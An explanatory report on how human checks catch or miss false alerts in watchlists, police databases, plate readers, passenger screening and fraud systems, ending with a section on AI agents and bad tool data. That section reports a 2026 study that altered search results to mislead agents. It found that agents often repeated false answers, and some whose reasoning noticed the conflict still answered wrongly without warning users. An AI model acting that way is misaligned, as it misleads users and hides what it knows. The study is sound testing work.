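The FBI-run screening centre logs calls from border officers, police and others who think they may have met someone on the terrorist watchlist. It logged more than 99,000 encounters from December 2003 to May 2007, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General. Analysts decided that 53.4 percent of these involved the listed person and 43.4 percent did not. They could not settle the other 3.2 percent and passed them to the FBI.

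On about 43,000 occasions, an analyst told the caller that this was the wrong person. The number of people was probably smaller, since a frequent flyer who shares a name with a suspect could appear in the log many times. GAO counted about 53,000 genuine matches in the same period and found that many were repeat encounters with the same people.

The 43.4 percent is the share of false alerts among those called in to the centre, and the share among all watchlist alerts was probably higher. An officer who can see that the listed man is 60 and the driver is 25 has little reason to call, so the most obvious mismatches never reach the log. Agencies were screening roughly 270 million people a month, while the centre logged about 2,400 calls a month. These figures don't show how many alerts officers dismissed on their own.

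The analysts also checked only whether the person matched the record, not whether the record belonged on the list. In the 2009 audit of FBI nominations, officials had 49 encounters with ten people who should already have been removed from the list. A perfectly accurate analyst would have confirmed all 49 as matches.

The people whom the analysts cleared may often have benefited only modestly. GAO found that even genuine matches were usually questioned and released, though some were arrested or refused entry. A namesake might have been spared a longer interview or a missed flight. The figures do not include how long people waited while an analyst identified them, and that wait is part of the harm to an innocent traveller.

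### Immigration hits

A second count covers hits for immigration violations that police got when they queried NCIC. *MPI Report Shows Database Errors Plague Federal Effort to Induce Immigration Enforcement* announced a 2005 study of these hits by the Migration Policy Institute, a think tank. From 2002 to 2004, the Department of Homeland Security, which enforces immigration law, could not confirm 42 percent of them. That was almost 9,000 cases, which implies a total of about 21,000 hits.

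The institute calls all the unconfirmed hits false positives, which is a little too strong, because a missing or incomplete file may have kept an official from confirming a real violation. The difference hardly matters to the officer at the roadside, since the federal government could not support the reason for holding the person, whether or not there was a violation.

Results varied widely by state. The department failed to confirm 90 percent of the calls from Maine but only 18 percent of those from California. Maine's rate may rest on a small number of calls, since Maine, unlike California, was not among the states that used the immigration records most. Officers may also have differed in which hits they thought worth a call. Either way, officers in both states would have misjudged how reliable a hit was if they had relied on the national figure of 42 percent.

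The counts are the government's own, from data the department released to settle part of a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The institute's conclusions go further than the counts. It said that the false hits had "likely caused wrongful detentions", which is plausible, since an officer has to keep a person somewhere while waiting for an answer. But it didn't report how many people were detained or how long officers waited for an answer, so the study gives good evidence that confirmation was necessary but very little about how much harm it prevented.

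### Airline passengers before and after review

In the EU, a person has to review every automated match between a passenger's booking and a police database or set of risk criteria. In a 2022 ruling, the Court of Justice cited a European Commission assessment that the automated analysis wrongly identified five out of six people, according to *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*, an article by the digital-rights network EDRi.

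EDRi regards this as proof that the analysis is unfit for its purpose. The court accepted the analysis on condition that a person reviews the results. The same figure can support both positions. If reviewers discard five of every six matches, most of the people the software flags are the wrong ones, and letting it decide alone would be indefensible. Even with review, officials look into the travel of five innocent people for every one they pass on, and some people will object to that even if nothing further happens.

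Reviewers in Austria confirmed a far smaller share of hits. According to EDRi, the Austrian unit received 7,633,867 records between February and 14 May 2019, and the software produced about 490 hits a day. The unit reported 51 confirmed matches, and staff intervened in 30 cases. EDRi also gives March as the start of processing, so the number of days is uncertain. At that daily rate, the software would have produced nearly 37,000 hits in 75 days or about 50,000 in 103 days. Reviewers therefore confirmed between one in 700 and one in 1,000 hits.

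The gap between one in 700 and one in six probably arises because the two counts start at different stages of the process. The Austrian hits may be raw results that include every shared name, while the Commission may have counted people only after a first sift. Some Austrian hits may still have been waiting for review, but that could hardly explain the gap, because the unit would have needed more than 6,000 confirmed matches to reach one in six.

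At five minutes a hit, Austria's 490 daily hits take about 41 hours of staff time and produce one confirmed match every day and a half to two days. A reviewer who rejected every hit unread would be right more than 99.8 percent of the time, so overall accuracy is almost useless for judging a reviewer. A better measure is how many of the rare genuine matches the reviewer notices, but these figures don't show how many genuine matches reviewers rejected.

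Reviewers may also not find out when they have confirmed a wrong match. The European Commission (2020) reported that in some countries the police and other authorities gave the passenger units limited feedback on the matches the units had passed on. The authorities cited confidentiality, data protection and open investigations. The units' staff said they needed this feedback to adjust their methods. A unit that never learns the outcome can keep confirming the same kind of wrong match for years.

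### Fraud findings with and without a person

None of these counts compares cases that a person reviewed with similar cases that no one reviewed. The closest thing to such a comparison comes from Michigan, where a computer system called MiDAS checked unemployment claims for fraud. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people between 2013 and 2015, who then lost their benefits. The state later agreed to a $20 million settlement.

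The State of Michigan reviewed 62,784 cases from October 2013 to August 2015 in which it had imposed a fraud penalty and the claimant had not appealed. The computer alone had decided 40,195 of them, and the state reversed 85 percent of those findings, or about 34,000. (The Ford School's explainer reports that the error rate reached 93 percent, which may refer to part of the period or to an earlier stage of the review.) In the other 22,589 cases, the computer had flagged the case and the agency had then referred it for investigation.

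Government Technology, a trade magazine, reported shortly before the review ended that findings with some human involvement had a lower, "though still significant", error rate.

This is weaker evidence for human review than it looks. The cases were not assigned at random, so those that a person reviewed may have differed from the start. If the agency referred the cases with the strongest evidence of fraud, their error rate would have been lower even if the investigators had made no difference. If it referred the most confusing cases, the investigators may have helped more than the comparison suggests.

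It is less surprising that many errors survived, because an investigator who reads only the data the computer used is unlikely to find errors in the data. Finding them requires new information, which an investigator could get by, for example, asking the employer or the claimant. The figures do not show how often Michigan's investigators did this.

### Comparing the counts

The table converts each result into the number of alerts that failed for each one that the checker upheld.

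| Alerts or findings that someone checked | Share not upheld | Not upheld for each one upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the screening centre, 2003–2007 | 43.4%, plus 3.2% undecided | 0.8 |
| NCIC immigration hits, 2002–2004 | 42% | 0.7 |
| EU passengers identified automatically | About 83% | 5 |
| Austrian passenger hits, 2019 | About 99.9% | Roughly 700 to 1,000 |
| Michigan fraud findings by computer alone, 2013–2015 | 85% | 5.7 |

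These numbers are not a fair way to rank the systems. A check that follows a loose search will reject nearly everything, while one that follows an officer's comparison of faces and birth dates will reject much less and may be just as good. The Michigan row differs from the others because its check came after the penalty.

A high rejection rate shows that acting on the raw alerts would have been reckless. A low rate could mean either that the alerts were accurate or that the checker agreed with them regardless of whether they were right.

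### Calls that officers do not make

A check prevents a wrong action only if somebody starts it, finishes it, sends it to the right place and waits for the answer. If each step happened 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all four would happen only 66 percent of the time (0.9^4), and about a third of false alerts would get through. The real rates are unknown, but there are documented failures at each step.

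The call to the screening centre is optional for local police, and officers often do not make it. GAO held 26 interviews with officials representing 55 police departments, sheriff's offices and similar bodies. In 12, officials believed their officers were not consistently calling when they should. In nine, they believed officers were calling. In two, they did not know, and the subject did not come up in the other three.

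These are managers' impressions, and GAO warns that they cannot be generalised. GAO chose four states (California, Michigan, Texas and Virginia) partly because police there had reported relatively many encounters. Officers in states with fewer reported encounters may have had even less practice.

Officials gave several reasons for the missing calls. Some officers did not know what the watchlist was for or what the FBI expected of them, some were too busy, and some never saw the instruction to call. In six interviews, officials said that the watchlist message could be hard to pick out, or even "buried", among all the unrelated information on the officer's screen. Officials in half the interviews doubted that all their officers were ready to handle an encounter.

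Training would help with some of this, but people forget it if they rarely use it. Only about 5 percent of confirmed watchlist encounters from fiscal years 2019 to 2024 involved state, local or tribal police, and most officials from dispatchers' associations told GAO that dispatchers might be unprepared because these encounters are so rare. An officer who took a course four years ago and has had no alerts since will depend almost entirely on the message. Making the instruction easier to see may do more good than another course, though GAO did not test this in its interviews.

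A skipped call matters less here than a skipped warrant check would, because police may not arrest or detain anyone on a watchlist alert alone. But without the call, no analyst can tell the officer that the driver is only a namesake, and the officer may go on treating the driver as a possible terrorist. If the driver really is on the list, investigators never learn about the encounter.

An FBI unit at the screening centre used to look for skipped calls by sampling the alerts that local police had received and checking for matching phone calls. It contacted the forces that had not called, explained why the calls mattered, and praised officers who had made them. The unit closed around 2020, partly for lack of resources. When GAO asked about it, officials could not supply any documents or name anyone who remembered the details.

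They also doubted that the centre could repeat the exercise for every encounter, given the volume. But a random sample of 400 alerts is enough to estimate the share without a call to within about five percentage points. It is harder to decide which of the missing calls were failures, because an officer who has correctly ruled out a match is not expected to call. GAO recommended that the FBI find out how consistently local police report encounters, and the FBI agreed. In 18 of the 26 interviews, officials said they would like such feedback.

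### An arrest that did not wait for the answer

In July 2004 Bennie Dean Herring went to the sheriff's department in Coffee County, Alabama, to collect something from his impounded truck. An investigator asked the county's warrant clerk whether Herring had any outstanding warrants. She found none in Coffee County and called her counterpart in neighbouring Dale County, whose computer showed an active warrant for failing to appear in court on a felony charge. The Coffee County clerk told the investigator and asked Dale County to fax a copy of the warrant.

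Without waiting for the fax, the investigator and a deputy followed Herring as he drove off, stopped him and arrested him. They found methamphetamine in his pocket and, in his vehicle, a pistol, which he could not legally possess as a convicted felon.

The Dale County clerk had meanwhile looked for the paper warrant and could not find it. She called the court, which told her it had recalled the warrant five months earlier. For some reason, the sheriff's computer did not show the recall. She alerted Coffee County immediately, and the clerk there radioed the investigator, but he had already made the arrest and the search. The exchange took ten to fifteen minutes.

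The check worked well. It found the stale record within minutes because the clerk looked for the document instead of relying on the computer entry. The officers would have had to wait only about as long as NCIC allows for an urgent reply. They knew who Herring was, and the supposed warrant was for a missed court date, so it is hard to see what danger required them to act first.

Herring argued that the courts should exclude the drugs and the gun from evidence. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against him five to four. The majority assumed that the arrest had violated the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. But Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that courts exclude evidence to deter police misconduct, and that an isolated, careless error in another county's record-keeping did not justify letting a guilty defendant go free, though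 reckless or systematic errors might.

The majority also found no fault with the Coffee County officers, and noted that the error came to light quickly because Coffee County had asked for the fax. But the fax could have prevented the arrest only if the officers had waited for it. The decision gives officers little reason to wait, so a force that wants them to will have to require it in its own rules.

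### A check that nobody finished

San Francisco police stopped Denise Green in 2009 after checking that the number from the plate reader was wanted, but nobody had read her whole plate. Techdirt's *Another Bogus Hit From A License Plate Reader Results In Another Citizen* (2014) describes the legal argument over whose fault that was.

The sergeant who stopped Green had taken the camera-car officer's silence to mean that the officer had read the plate. A trial judge accepted that as a "good faith, reasonable mistake" and ruled for the police in Green's lawsuit without a trial. The Ninth Circuit overturned that ruling in 2014. In its view, the silence should have prompted the sergeant to check for himself. The court left a jury to decide whether the police had acted reasonably, and did not itself find them liable.

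As a further check, the sergeant radioed the officer in the camera car to ask what the flagged car looked like, and the officer said it was a dark burgundy Lexus. This confirmed that the sergeant was behind the car the camera had scanned, but not that the car was stolen. To check that, he needed to compare it with the record of the stolen vehicle, which dispatch had already described as a grey truck. The radio call made matters worse, probably by making him more confident.

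Officers sometimes try to finish a check and cannot. Techdirt mentions another driver, a lawyer, whose plate was misread by one character by a plate reader. The police tried to verify the plate, but heavy traffic prevented them, and they still approached him with guns drawn. Techdirt supposes that they feared losing a car thief across the state line. Their attempt to verify the plate would have satisfied the Los Angeles rule.

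### A request that went to the wrong address

Most of the failures described so far led police to act against someone when they should not have, but a failed check can also let the right person go. HSToday, a homeland security news site, summarises one such case, which the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general investigated.

On 17 April 2022 the Border Patrol caught a migrant and 14 family members in Yuma, Arizona. The screening centre could not tell whether the migrant was on the terrorist watchlist and asked the border agency's targeting centre to arrange an interview. The agency sent the interview request to the wrong email address. The targeting centre also asked staff at the Yuma processing centre for help, but they were dealing with a surge of arrivals and did not reply. At some point the agency obtained the information the screening centre wanted but never passed it on.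 The processing centre released the family after two days.

Two days after that, the migrant checked in for a flight from Palm Springs to Tampa. The routine airport security check gave the screening centre enough information to confirm that the migrant was on the list. Immigration officers arrested the migrant on 6 May, 17 days after the release. They had wanted to read the paper file first, for their own safety, and it took eight days to arrive.

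In Yuma, nobody had to deal with the missing reply before the release went ahead, and the agency treated an unanswered question much like a no. That was a more serious weakness than the wrong email address, which was a trivial error, and some messages will always go astray. The NCIC rules at least bring in someone else when a request goes unanswered.

Holding people until every doubt is resolved would not be a satisfactory rule either. In the early years, the screening centre could not settle 3.2 percent of its calls, or roughly 3,000 encounters, and some of the people involved were surely innocent. The inspector general recommended that the agency keep its address lists up to date and find better ways to resolve doubtful matches before releasing anyone. The department agreed to both recommendations.

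### Stops after plate-reader alerts

In February 2026 a camera in Sherwood, Arkansas, misread the plate of an SUV. Police ordered a couple out at gunpoint and handcuffed them while their six-week-old baby was alone in the back. The officers took several minutes to discover the mistake. The Institute for Justice opens its 2026 review of plate-reader errors with this case. In nearly two thirds of the 27 cases it analyzed, officers discovered the error only after pointing their guns at innocent people.

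The institute litigates against plate readers, and its cases are not a representative sample, since a stop at gunpoint is far more likely to reach a newspaper or a court than one that ends with an apology. The true share of mistaken stops in which police draw their guns is therefore probably well below two thirds. The cases still show that police forces in many parts of the country have carried out the most dangerous part of a stop before making the check that would have shown it was unnecessary.

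Lack of time only partly explains this. In June 2026, police in Plymouth, Minnesota, followed a motoring journalist for days because of a misread plate on a Range Rover he was testing, then detained him and his wife in a shop's car park. The police had enough time before the stop to read the plate by eye and phone the owner of the record.

In some of the longest detentions on the institute's list, the usual confirmation call might not have helped. Police in Atlanta used plate-reader images to identify a doctoral student as the suspect in a road-rage shooting, and he spent 30 days in jail. Two drivers in Florida spent 12 and 13 days in jail after police mistook their cars for ones involved in a chase and a fatal accident. Investigators in such cases already know that the crime took place, and no other agency can tell them that the record is out of date. The link between the crime and the car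 is in doubt, and confirming it requires independent evidence. In Reidsville, North Carolina, police accused a driver of reckless driving based on a camera image, and the driver himself had that evidence, a restaurant receipt showing that he had been somewhere else.

Oak Park, a village near Chicago, is the only place in the institute's review that publishes regular figures on mistaken stops. It had Flock cameras from 2022 until it ended the contract in August 2025. In a typical reporting period, at least a third of the traffic stops that followed a Flock alert ended with police letting the driver go because of a problem with the data.

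That is a better measure than most because it counts stops and leaves out alerts that officers ignored. The result is also close to the rough figure of 32 percent for Los Angeles. But Oak Park is small and may have had only a handful of stops in each period, in which case one or two mistakes would change the share a lot. The institute's summary does not give the total number of stops or separate misread plates from outdated records.

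The village's oversight board concluded in 2025 that there was "no evidence whatsoever" of the cameras playing a meaningful role in a criminal investigation there. Even if correct, this finding doesn't show how well confirmation works, because a force's procedure could be careful or careless whether or not its cameras are useful.

The main counterexample is Roseville, California, where police say that none of the 1,011 misreads led to a stop or an arrest. If they are right, a check at a desk can filter out even very unreliable alerts before an officer gets near the car. However, the claim comes from the department itself and does not cover stale records.

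### What the counts leave out

Hit confirmation through NCIC is the most important of these procedures because it comes before so many arrests and seizures. None of the counts shows how often the entering agency answers within ten minutes or an hour, or how often it answers no. The immigration study comes closest, but it covers one unusual group of records from more than twenty years ago.

The records needed for a count should exist, since agencies are supposed to keep their confirmation messages. The FBI audits each state's NCIC operations every three years, and the states audit the agencies that use the system. An auditor could sample confirmation requests and record whether the police were holding someone while they waited, the time until the first reply, and the time until a definite yes or no, which can come days later.

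The share of refusals would be harder to interpret. If agencies in one state refuse only 2 percent of requests, their records may be excellent, or their clerks may be confirming hits from the same computer entry that caused them, as the Dale County clerk did at first. To find out which, an auditor would have to pull the paper files for a sample of confirmed hits and call the court or the victim. If 5 percent of the confirmed records turned out to be invalid, the low refusal rate would be a sign of poor checking.

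When the agency rejects a hit, the officer should let the person go unless there is another reason for an arrest. None of the counts shows how long that took or whether the agency then corrected the record, which would also be useful to know. If the agency did not correct it, the next officer to query the same name or plate would get the same hit.

These gaps also matter in court. After *Herring*, a defendant seeking to exclude evidence from a mistaken arrest generally has to show that the police kept their records recklessly or that errors were systematic. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg asked in her dissent how a defendant without money was supposed to do that. A lawyer cannot show a pattern from one recalled warrant. Police counts of failed confirmations could reveal one, but the decision gives the police no incentive to start keeping them.

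## Correcting the record and answering for the harm

An officer who finds that an alert was false can let the driver go, but someone still has to tell the record's owner. The owner then has to correct the record, and the correction has to reach every copy. Until then, police may stop the same driver again.

A match error needs a different remedy, because the record itself may be correct. The matching system should store the fact that this car or person is not the listed one.

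### Repeated stops in Colorado

According to the Institute for Justice, the cases of the three Colorado drivers whom police stopped repeatedly date from August 2025, December 2025 and April 2026. The last of these drivers, Kyle Dausman, lives in Cherry Hills Village, near Denver. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras Are Going To Get Drivers Killed* describes his case, based on reporting by 9NEWS, a local television station.

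Dausman's plate resembles that of a man with an arrest warrant. Colorado plates can contain both the letter O and the numeral zero, and whoever entered the warrant listed the plate both ways. A camera could therefore read Dausman's plate correctly and still produce an alert. The village's police chief, Jason Lyons, said the double listing was deliberate.

The second time Cherry Hills Village police stopped Dausman, the officer recognised him and quickly sent him on his way. Lyons then suppressed the Flock alerts for Dausman's truck, but he could do this only within the village. The warrant entry was still in the state's crime database, and Wilkins reports in *Man Trapped in Dystopian Nightmare Thanks to AI Surveillance Cameras* that the surrounding county has at least 283 plate readers.

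When Dausman tried to have the entry corrected, the Gilpin County courts and sheriff's office told him he had to provide the suspect's name. Nobody would give it to him, because the investigation was still open. The sheriff's office told 9NEWS that the warrant belonged to the Colorado State Patrol. The State Patrol said that it was Gilpin County's and that only the county could fix it.

The agencies did not need a name from Dausman. An official with access to the warrant could have compared it with Dausman's driving licence and looked up the suspect's real plate in the registration files, without telling him anything about the suspect. The bigger obstacle was that neither agency accepted the record as its own.

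Jalopnik's writer would get a new plate in Dausman's position, but objects that Dausman should not have to solve the problem. Carscoops reports that Colorado no longer issues plates with the letter O in the fourth position, which should prevent some future mix-ups but does not help drivers who already have such a plate.

Police in Gunnison, Colorado, went further after a camera misread a plate. Dispatchers had twice told an officer that the car was not stolen, but he still stopped a mother and two teenagers at gunpoint. According to The Denver Focal's *Gunnison police stop mother and teens at gunpoint* (2026), the department apologised and stopped responding to Flock alerts. This protects drivers from false alerts, but officers will also miss the true ones.

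### From a lost plate to a stop in Minnesota

One bad entry can affect several drivers. In June 2026 Joel Feder, an editor at the car website The Drive, was testing a Range Rover in Plymouth, Minnesota. Jaguar Land Rover's press cars have New Jersey manufacturer plates, with two digits much smaller than the other characters. Feder's plate was 34 10 DTM. Another press car's plate, 34 03 DTM, had gone missing during a photo shoot in the Los Angeles area, and on 24 June it went into NCIC as 34 DTM.

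It is unclear who left out the small digits. According to Plymouth Police Department's *Incident Report* (2026), the company reported the loss, while Jalopnik's *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras Working* attributes the report to a production studio. Either could have given an incomplete number, or the police could have recorded it wrongly. The incident report names the Los Angeles Police Department as the agency responsible, but Feder later concluded that it was the county sheriff's Malibu/Lost Hills station, as he explained in The Drive's *I Reported on Flock's Cameras. Now I'm One of the System's Mistakes*.

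The entry also listed a lost plate as stolen. Feder says police file lost plates this way because somebody may find one and put it on a car. But the NCIC rules posted by UCJIS allow police to enter a plate as stolen only after a theft report, which a lost plate would not normally have.

New Jersey's motor vehicle agency might have caught the missing digits. NCIC's *License Plate* (2017), an older version of the rules, says the state that issued a plate may check an entry against its own files and tell the entering agency about any errors. But the check is optional, and only four days passed between the entry and the stop.

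According to FOX 9's *Flock camera error leads to Minnesota car reviewer being swarmed by cops*, Plymouth police received their first alert on 26 June but could not find the Range Rover, which was in Feder's garage. After another alert on 28 June, an officer looked up 34DTM in NCIC and found it listed as a lost manufacturer's plate. He had used the number in the alert, so the search returned the same faulty entry. A search for the full number on the car would probably have returned nothing.

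The officers then found the Range Rover empty outside a shop and waited. When Feder and his wife got in, four police cars boxed them in. Early reports called the alert a misread, but Feder says the officers' close-up photograph clearly showed the small 10. The alert was one of the partial matches that Flock's software is designed to make.

A phone call to Jaguar Land Rover cleared up the mistake, but as in Brian Hofer's case, the person who could explain it did not own the police record. Plymouth police could not correct the entry, so they advised the company to contact the Los Angeles police, which was the wrong agency if Feder is right about the sheriff's station.

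The officers also told Feder not to drive the car until the fleet's staff collected it the next day. In *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over ‘Stolen’ Plates*, Feder (2026) writes that one officer warned him that police in the next town might stop him again. Cameras in Minnesota had flagged four other cars with similar plates that week.

In Nebraska, an officer held another journalist, Tim Esterdahl, for 90 minutes on a hot afternoon. Esterdahl was driving a Range Rover Sport with a plate from the same series. The officer soon concluded that the car was probably not stolen but could not find its VIN in the police database. Manufacturers' press cars are often missing because nobody has yet sold or registered them in the usual way. Pickup Truck Talk's *Flock Camera AI Screw-Up Led to My 90-Minute Police Traffic Stop* (2026), Esterdahl's own account, adds that a replacement plate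 had reached the regional fleet office the day before but was not yet on the car.

Esterdahl's article implies that the stop took place on 15 July, although the Institute for Justice lists it under June. If the July date is right, the entry was still causing stops 17 days after Plymouth police discovered the error. Feder said at about the same time that he believed someone had corrected the record, but he had no proof.

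Each organisation could point to a mistake by another. Flock's spokesman, Josh Thomas, told Feder that the officers should have checked the photograph. Plymouth's police chief, Eric Fadden, admitted that his officers had missed the 10 but said that they had followed procedure. The Los Angeles sheriff's department did not return The Drive's calls. Its plate-reader policy, *Automated License Plate Recognition (ALPR) System*, requires staff to verify alerts because hot lists may be out of date. This may protect drivers in Los Angeles from other agencies' mistakes, but it does not help drivers in Minnesota when the department itself makes the mistake.

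Feder suggested that Flock distinguish partial matches from complete ones, and Thomas called this "fair feedback". Police would still get alerts for partial plates, but they would see that the car's plate had extra characters. NCIC could also reject or query an entry that is meant to be a full plate number but does not fit any format the issuing state uses.

### How travellers can complain

Travellers have a more formal way to challenge a mistake than drivers do. People who have been delayed, searched or refused boarding can apply to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program, which TSA, the airport security agency, runs. If the complaint concerns the terrorist watchlist, the Threat Screening Center reviews the record with the agencies that supplied the information.

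The applicant gets a letter that does not normally reveal whether he or she was on the list. It may say that the government has made any necessary changes to the applicant's records. It may also include a redress number, which the applicant can enter when buying airline tickets.

That number helps with match errors. TSA adds a wrongly matched traveller to its Cleared List, and the border agency can create an override record so that its officers do not pull the person aside again for the same reason. Neither step changes the suspect's record, which may be accurate. A similar note about Dausman's truck, shared with every police force that uses the warrant entry, would have helped him far more than blocking alerts in one village.

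After the ordinary review, Americans who have been refused boarding because they are on the No Fly List can ask the government to confirm their status and, where possible, give reasons. They can then submit evidence. If they appeal, the head of TSA can keep them on the list, remove them, move them to a less restrictive list or send the case back to the screening centre.

According to GAO, only nine US persons asked for this additional information between December 2021 and September 2023. By the end of that period, one had been moved to a less restrictive list and the other eight cases were still open. One person appealed to the head of TSA, who closed the case without removing the person from the list.

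The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2007 that the screening centre took an average of 67 days to close a complaint. GAO's August 2025 report gives no comparable average, and watchlist complaints still had no overall time limit. GAO recommended setting one. It also recommended that the FBI, the National Counterterrorism Center and other agencies monitor whether they met their own deadlines.

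If someone who has already complained files a lawsuit, the screening centre's informal policy gives the relevant agencies ten days to send any updates that might affect the person's status. The centre could set a similar deadline for every complaint. The 289 watchlist complaints from US persons in GAO's figures average about 13 a month, which seems manageable, although complaints from other travellers would add to the work.

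### Who pays for a false alert

The person named or stopped is usually the first to be harmed, and the harm can last much longer than the stop. After a police dog injured Brandon Upchurch in Toledo, Ohio, he could no longer lift heavy objects or drive a forklift. Jalopnik reports that he sold his truck to pay the rent but still lost his home. It also notes that police spoke politely to Feder and Dausman, who are white, but not to Upchurch or Brittney Gilliam's family, who are Black. Four cases are too few to show how common that difference is, but they do show that the harm from the same kind of error depends heavily on how officers respond.

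Compensation may come from an organisation that did not cause the error. In Hofer's case, the sheriff whose deputies made the stop paid the settlement, although another organisation had failed to update the record. This gives police who receive an alert a reason to check it, but gives the record owner much less reason to be careful.

Credit agencies have a more direct duty under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires them to follow reasonable procedures to ensure the "maximum possible accuracy" of their reports. If a consumer disputes an item, the agency normally has 30 days to investigate, and must correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or cannot verify. For a wilful violation, consumers can claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving a financial loss, and a jury can add punitive damages.

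A jury found that TransUnion had wilfully broken this law when it linked Sergio Ramirez and thousands of others to names on the sanctions list. It awarded each person in the case about $7,300, about $60 million in total. The Ninth Circuit reduced the total to about $40 million.

In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that most of the 8,185 class members could not recover damages in federal court. The Court found that the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to third parties had suffered a concrete harm, similar to the harm a false statement does to someone's reputation. The other 6,332 had not, because the misleading alerts had stayed in TransUnion's files. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared these alerts to a defamatory letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that TransUnion had violated a legal duty it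 owed to each person, which should be enough for a lawsuit.

Under this ruling, a false alert is generally grounds for damages only once it reaches someone who might act on it. That makes sense if damages are meant to compensate people for past harm. The rule is less useful for prevention, because an alert that hasn't harmed anyone yet can later lead a lender to refuse someone a loan.

A supplier can also try to make its customers responsible for checking alerts. TransUnion told dealers in its contracts not to turn someone away solely because of a sanctions alert, but Ramirez's dealer did so anyway. Flock likewise told FOX 9 that alerts are leads and that officers should independently verify the plate, the vehicle and the circumstances. This is good advice, and the police are better placed than Flock to look at the car. But Flock chose how its software handles extra characters and presents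 the match, so it should bear some of the responsibility for a misleading alert.

### Exemptions for police databases

The Privacy Act of 1974 requires the records federal agencies use to make decisions about people to be accurate, relevant, timely and complete enough to be fair. The Justice Department exempted NCIC from this accuracy requirement in 2003. The FBI's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2019) lists that exemption, along with exemptions from the rights to see a record, have it amended and sue under the Act. The notice also mentions proposed revisions to the rules, but the accuracy exemption appears to remain in force.

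People can still write to the FBI to ask for a correction, and officials can waive the exemptions if this would not interfere with law enforcement. The Act also requires agencies to make reasonable efforts to check records before giving them to anyone outside the federal government. The exemption does not cover this narrower duty, but an individual may struggle to enforce it without a clear right to sue. NCIC's accuracy and validation rules still apply to police forces, but periodic compliance audits do little to immediately help a driver who needs one entry changed.

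People can also challenge unreliable data under the Constitution, as in *Gonzalez v. ICE*. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asks local jails to hold people for up to two days beyond their normal release so that it can take them into custody. It has issued many of these requests after searching databases, without interviewing the person, including one for Gerardo Gonzalez, a US citizen. In 2019 a federal judge ruled that the databases were too unreliable for this purpose and barred an ICE centre in California from issuing requests based on them alone.

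The Ninth Circuit set that order aside in 2020 because the judge had not properly established whether errors in the databases were systematic enough to make the searches unreliable. It also held that people detained on such a request are entitled to a prompt review by a neutral decision-maker. The ruling makes it hard to challenge a whole database without good figures on its errors, but a prompt review can help someone who lacks them, because the reviewer can look at the evidence in that person's case.

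### The case for secrecy

The government argues that telling people they are on the terrorist watchlist could reveal its sources and methods, and could lead suspects to change their behaviour, avoid detection or destroy evidence. The Justice Department says it exempted NCIC from the accuracy duty because investigators cannot know in advance which information is accurate or relevant, and because a detail that looks outdated may become important later.

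Critics reply that people cannot correct a record they are not allowed to see. Michael Soyfer of the Institute for Justice says drivers should not have to prove their innocence at the roadside because a camera made a mistake. Dausman told 9NEWS that there was "really no easy way to get out of the system".

The case for secrecy is strong when an answer would tell a real suspect that he or she is under investigation. Secrecy is a poor reason for a slow review, since officials can check and correct a record without disclosing its contents. It also does not justify keeping the average time complaints take from the public.

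The argument about accuracy also fits some records better than others. An intelligence report may be uncertain for years, but a clerk can compare a plate number with a theft report or ask a court whether a warrant is still valid. The Justice Department could keep the exemption for terrorism files and drop it for stolen plates and warrants. The FBI might object that other agencies make most of those entries and hold the documents behind them. To meet that objection, a narrower rule could require the FBI to pass every credible report of an error to the agency that owns the record, and to suspend the entry if that agency does not answer by a deadline.

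## How AI agents treat wrong or outdated data

If nobody corrects a wrong or outdated record, an AI agent receives it as an ordinary result from one of its tools. In 2026 several research groups planted errors in what agents read and counted how many ended up in the agents' answers or actions. None of these tests used police or sanctions alerts, but some of the planted errors closely resemble an outdated record.

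### False search results

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models 418 factual questions and a web search tool. Before an agent saw the search results, another model rewrote them to support a wrong answer. In some runs the wrong answer was plausible because it was a real value that had once been correct or was easy to confuse with the right one, such as Olaf Scholz for the current German chancellor. In other runs it was an invented name, an absurd number, or the answer to a different question, such as "11" when the question asked for the chancellor.

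Agents that received the plausible answer repeated it 68.0 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent for invented answers and 12.6 percent for unrelated ones.

Repeating a search result can be reasonable when a model doesn't know the answer, so the researchers also asked each question three times without the tool and looked separately at the questions a model got right at least twice. Even on these, the plausible false results replaced the correct answer 56.4 percent of the time. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered "Albert II" after reading the altered results.

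Agents were less likely to repeat false calculations (35.5 percent of the time) or false claims in another model's document summaries (40.1 percent). But in a harder test, where agents answered questions about a long text using only another model's report on it, they adopted 94.7 percent of the false claims. An agent that reads only a summary of a case file would be in a similar position.

Most of the 14 models were the smaller or cheaper ones in their families. The researchers also put 90 of the search questions to Grok 4.6, GPT-5.4 and two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. These four adopted the plausible false answer 49 to 59 percent of the time, and 33 to 40 percent of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching. They were somewhat more resistant than the 14, but not enough to rely on. The samples are small, and newer models may do better.

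Only 4.2 percent of the final answers that repeated a false search result or calculation included a warning to the user. The share was 1.5 percent without Muse Glimmer, a model that warned users in about half of its search cases. But when two Qwen models adopted a false calculation, the reasoning they wrote before answering mentioned a conflict in 88 to 96 percent of cases and contained the correct number in 64 to 73 percent.

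Yang and colleagues then tried adding instructions to the prompt of six of the models.

| Instruction to the agent | False search results adopted | False calculations adopted | Accuracy with correct search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 40.2% | 94.2% |
| Compare results with what you already know | 67.6% | 31.2% | 90.9% |
| Use the tools again to verify conflicting results | 70.0% | 30.4% | 94.2% |
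| Tell the user about conflicts | 72.0% | 38.6% | 93.3% |

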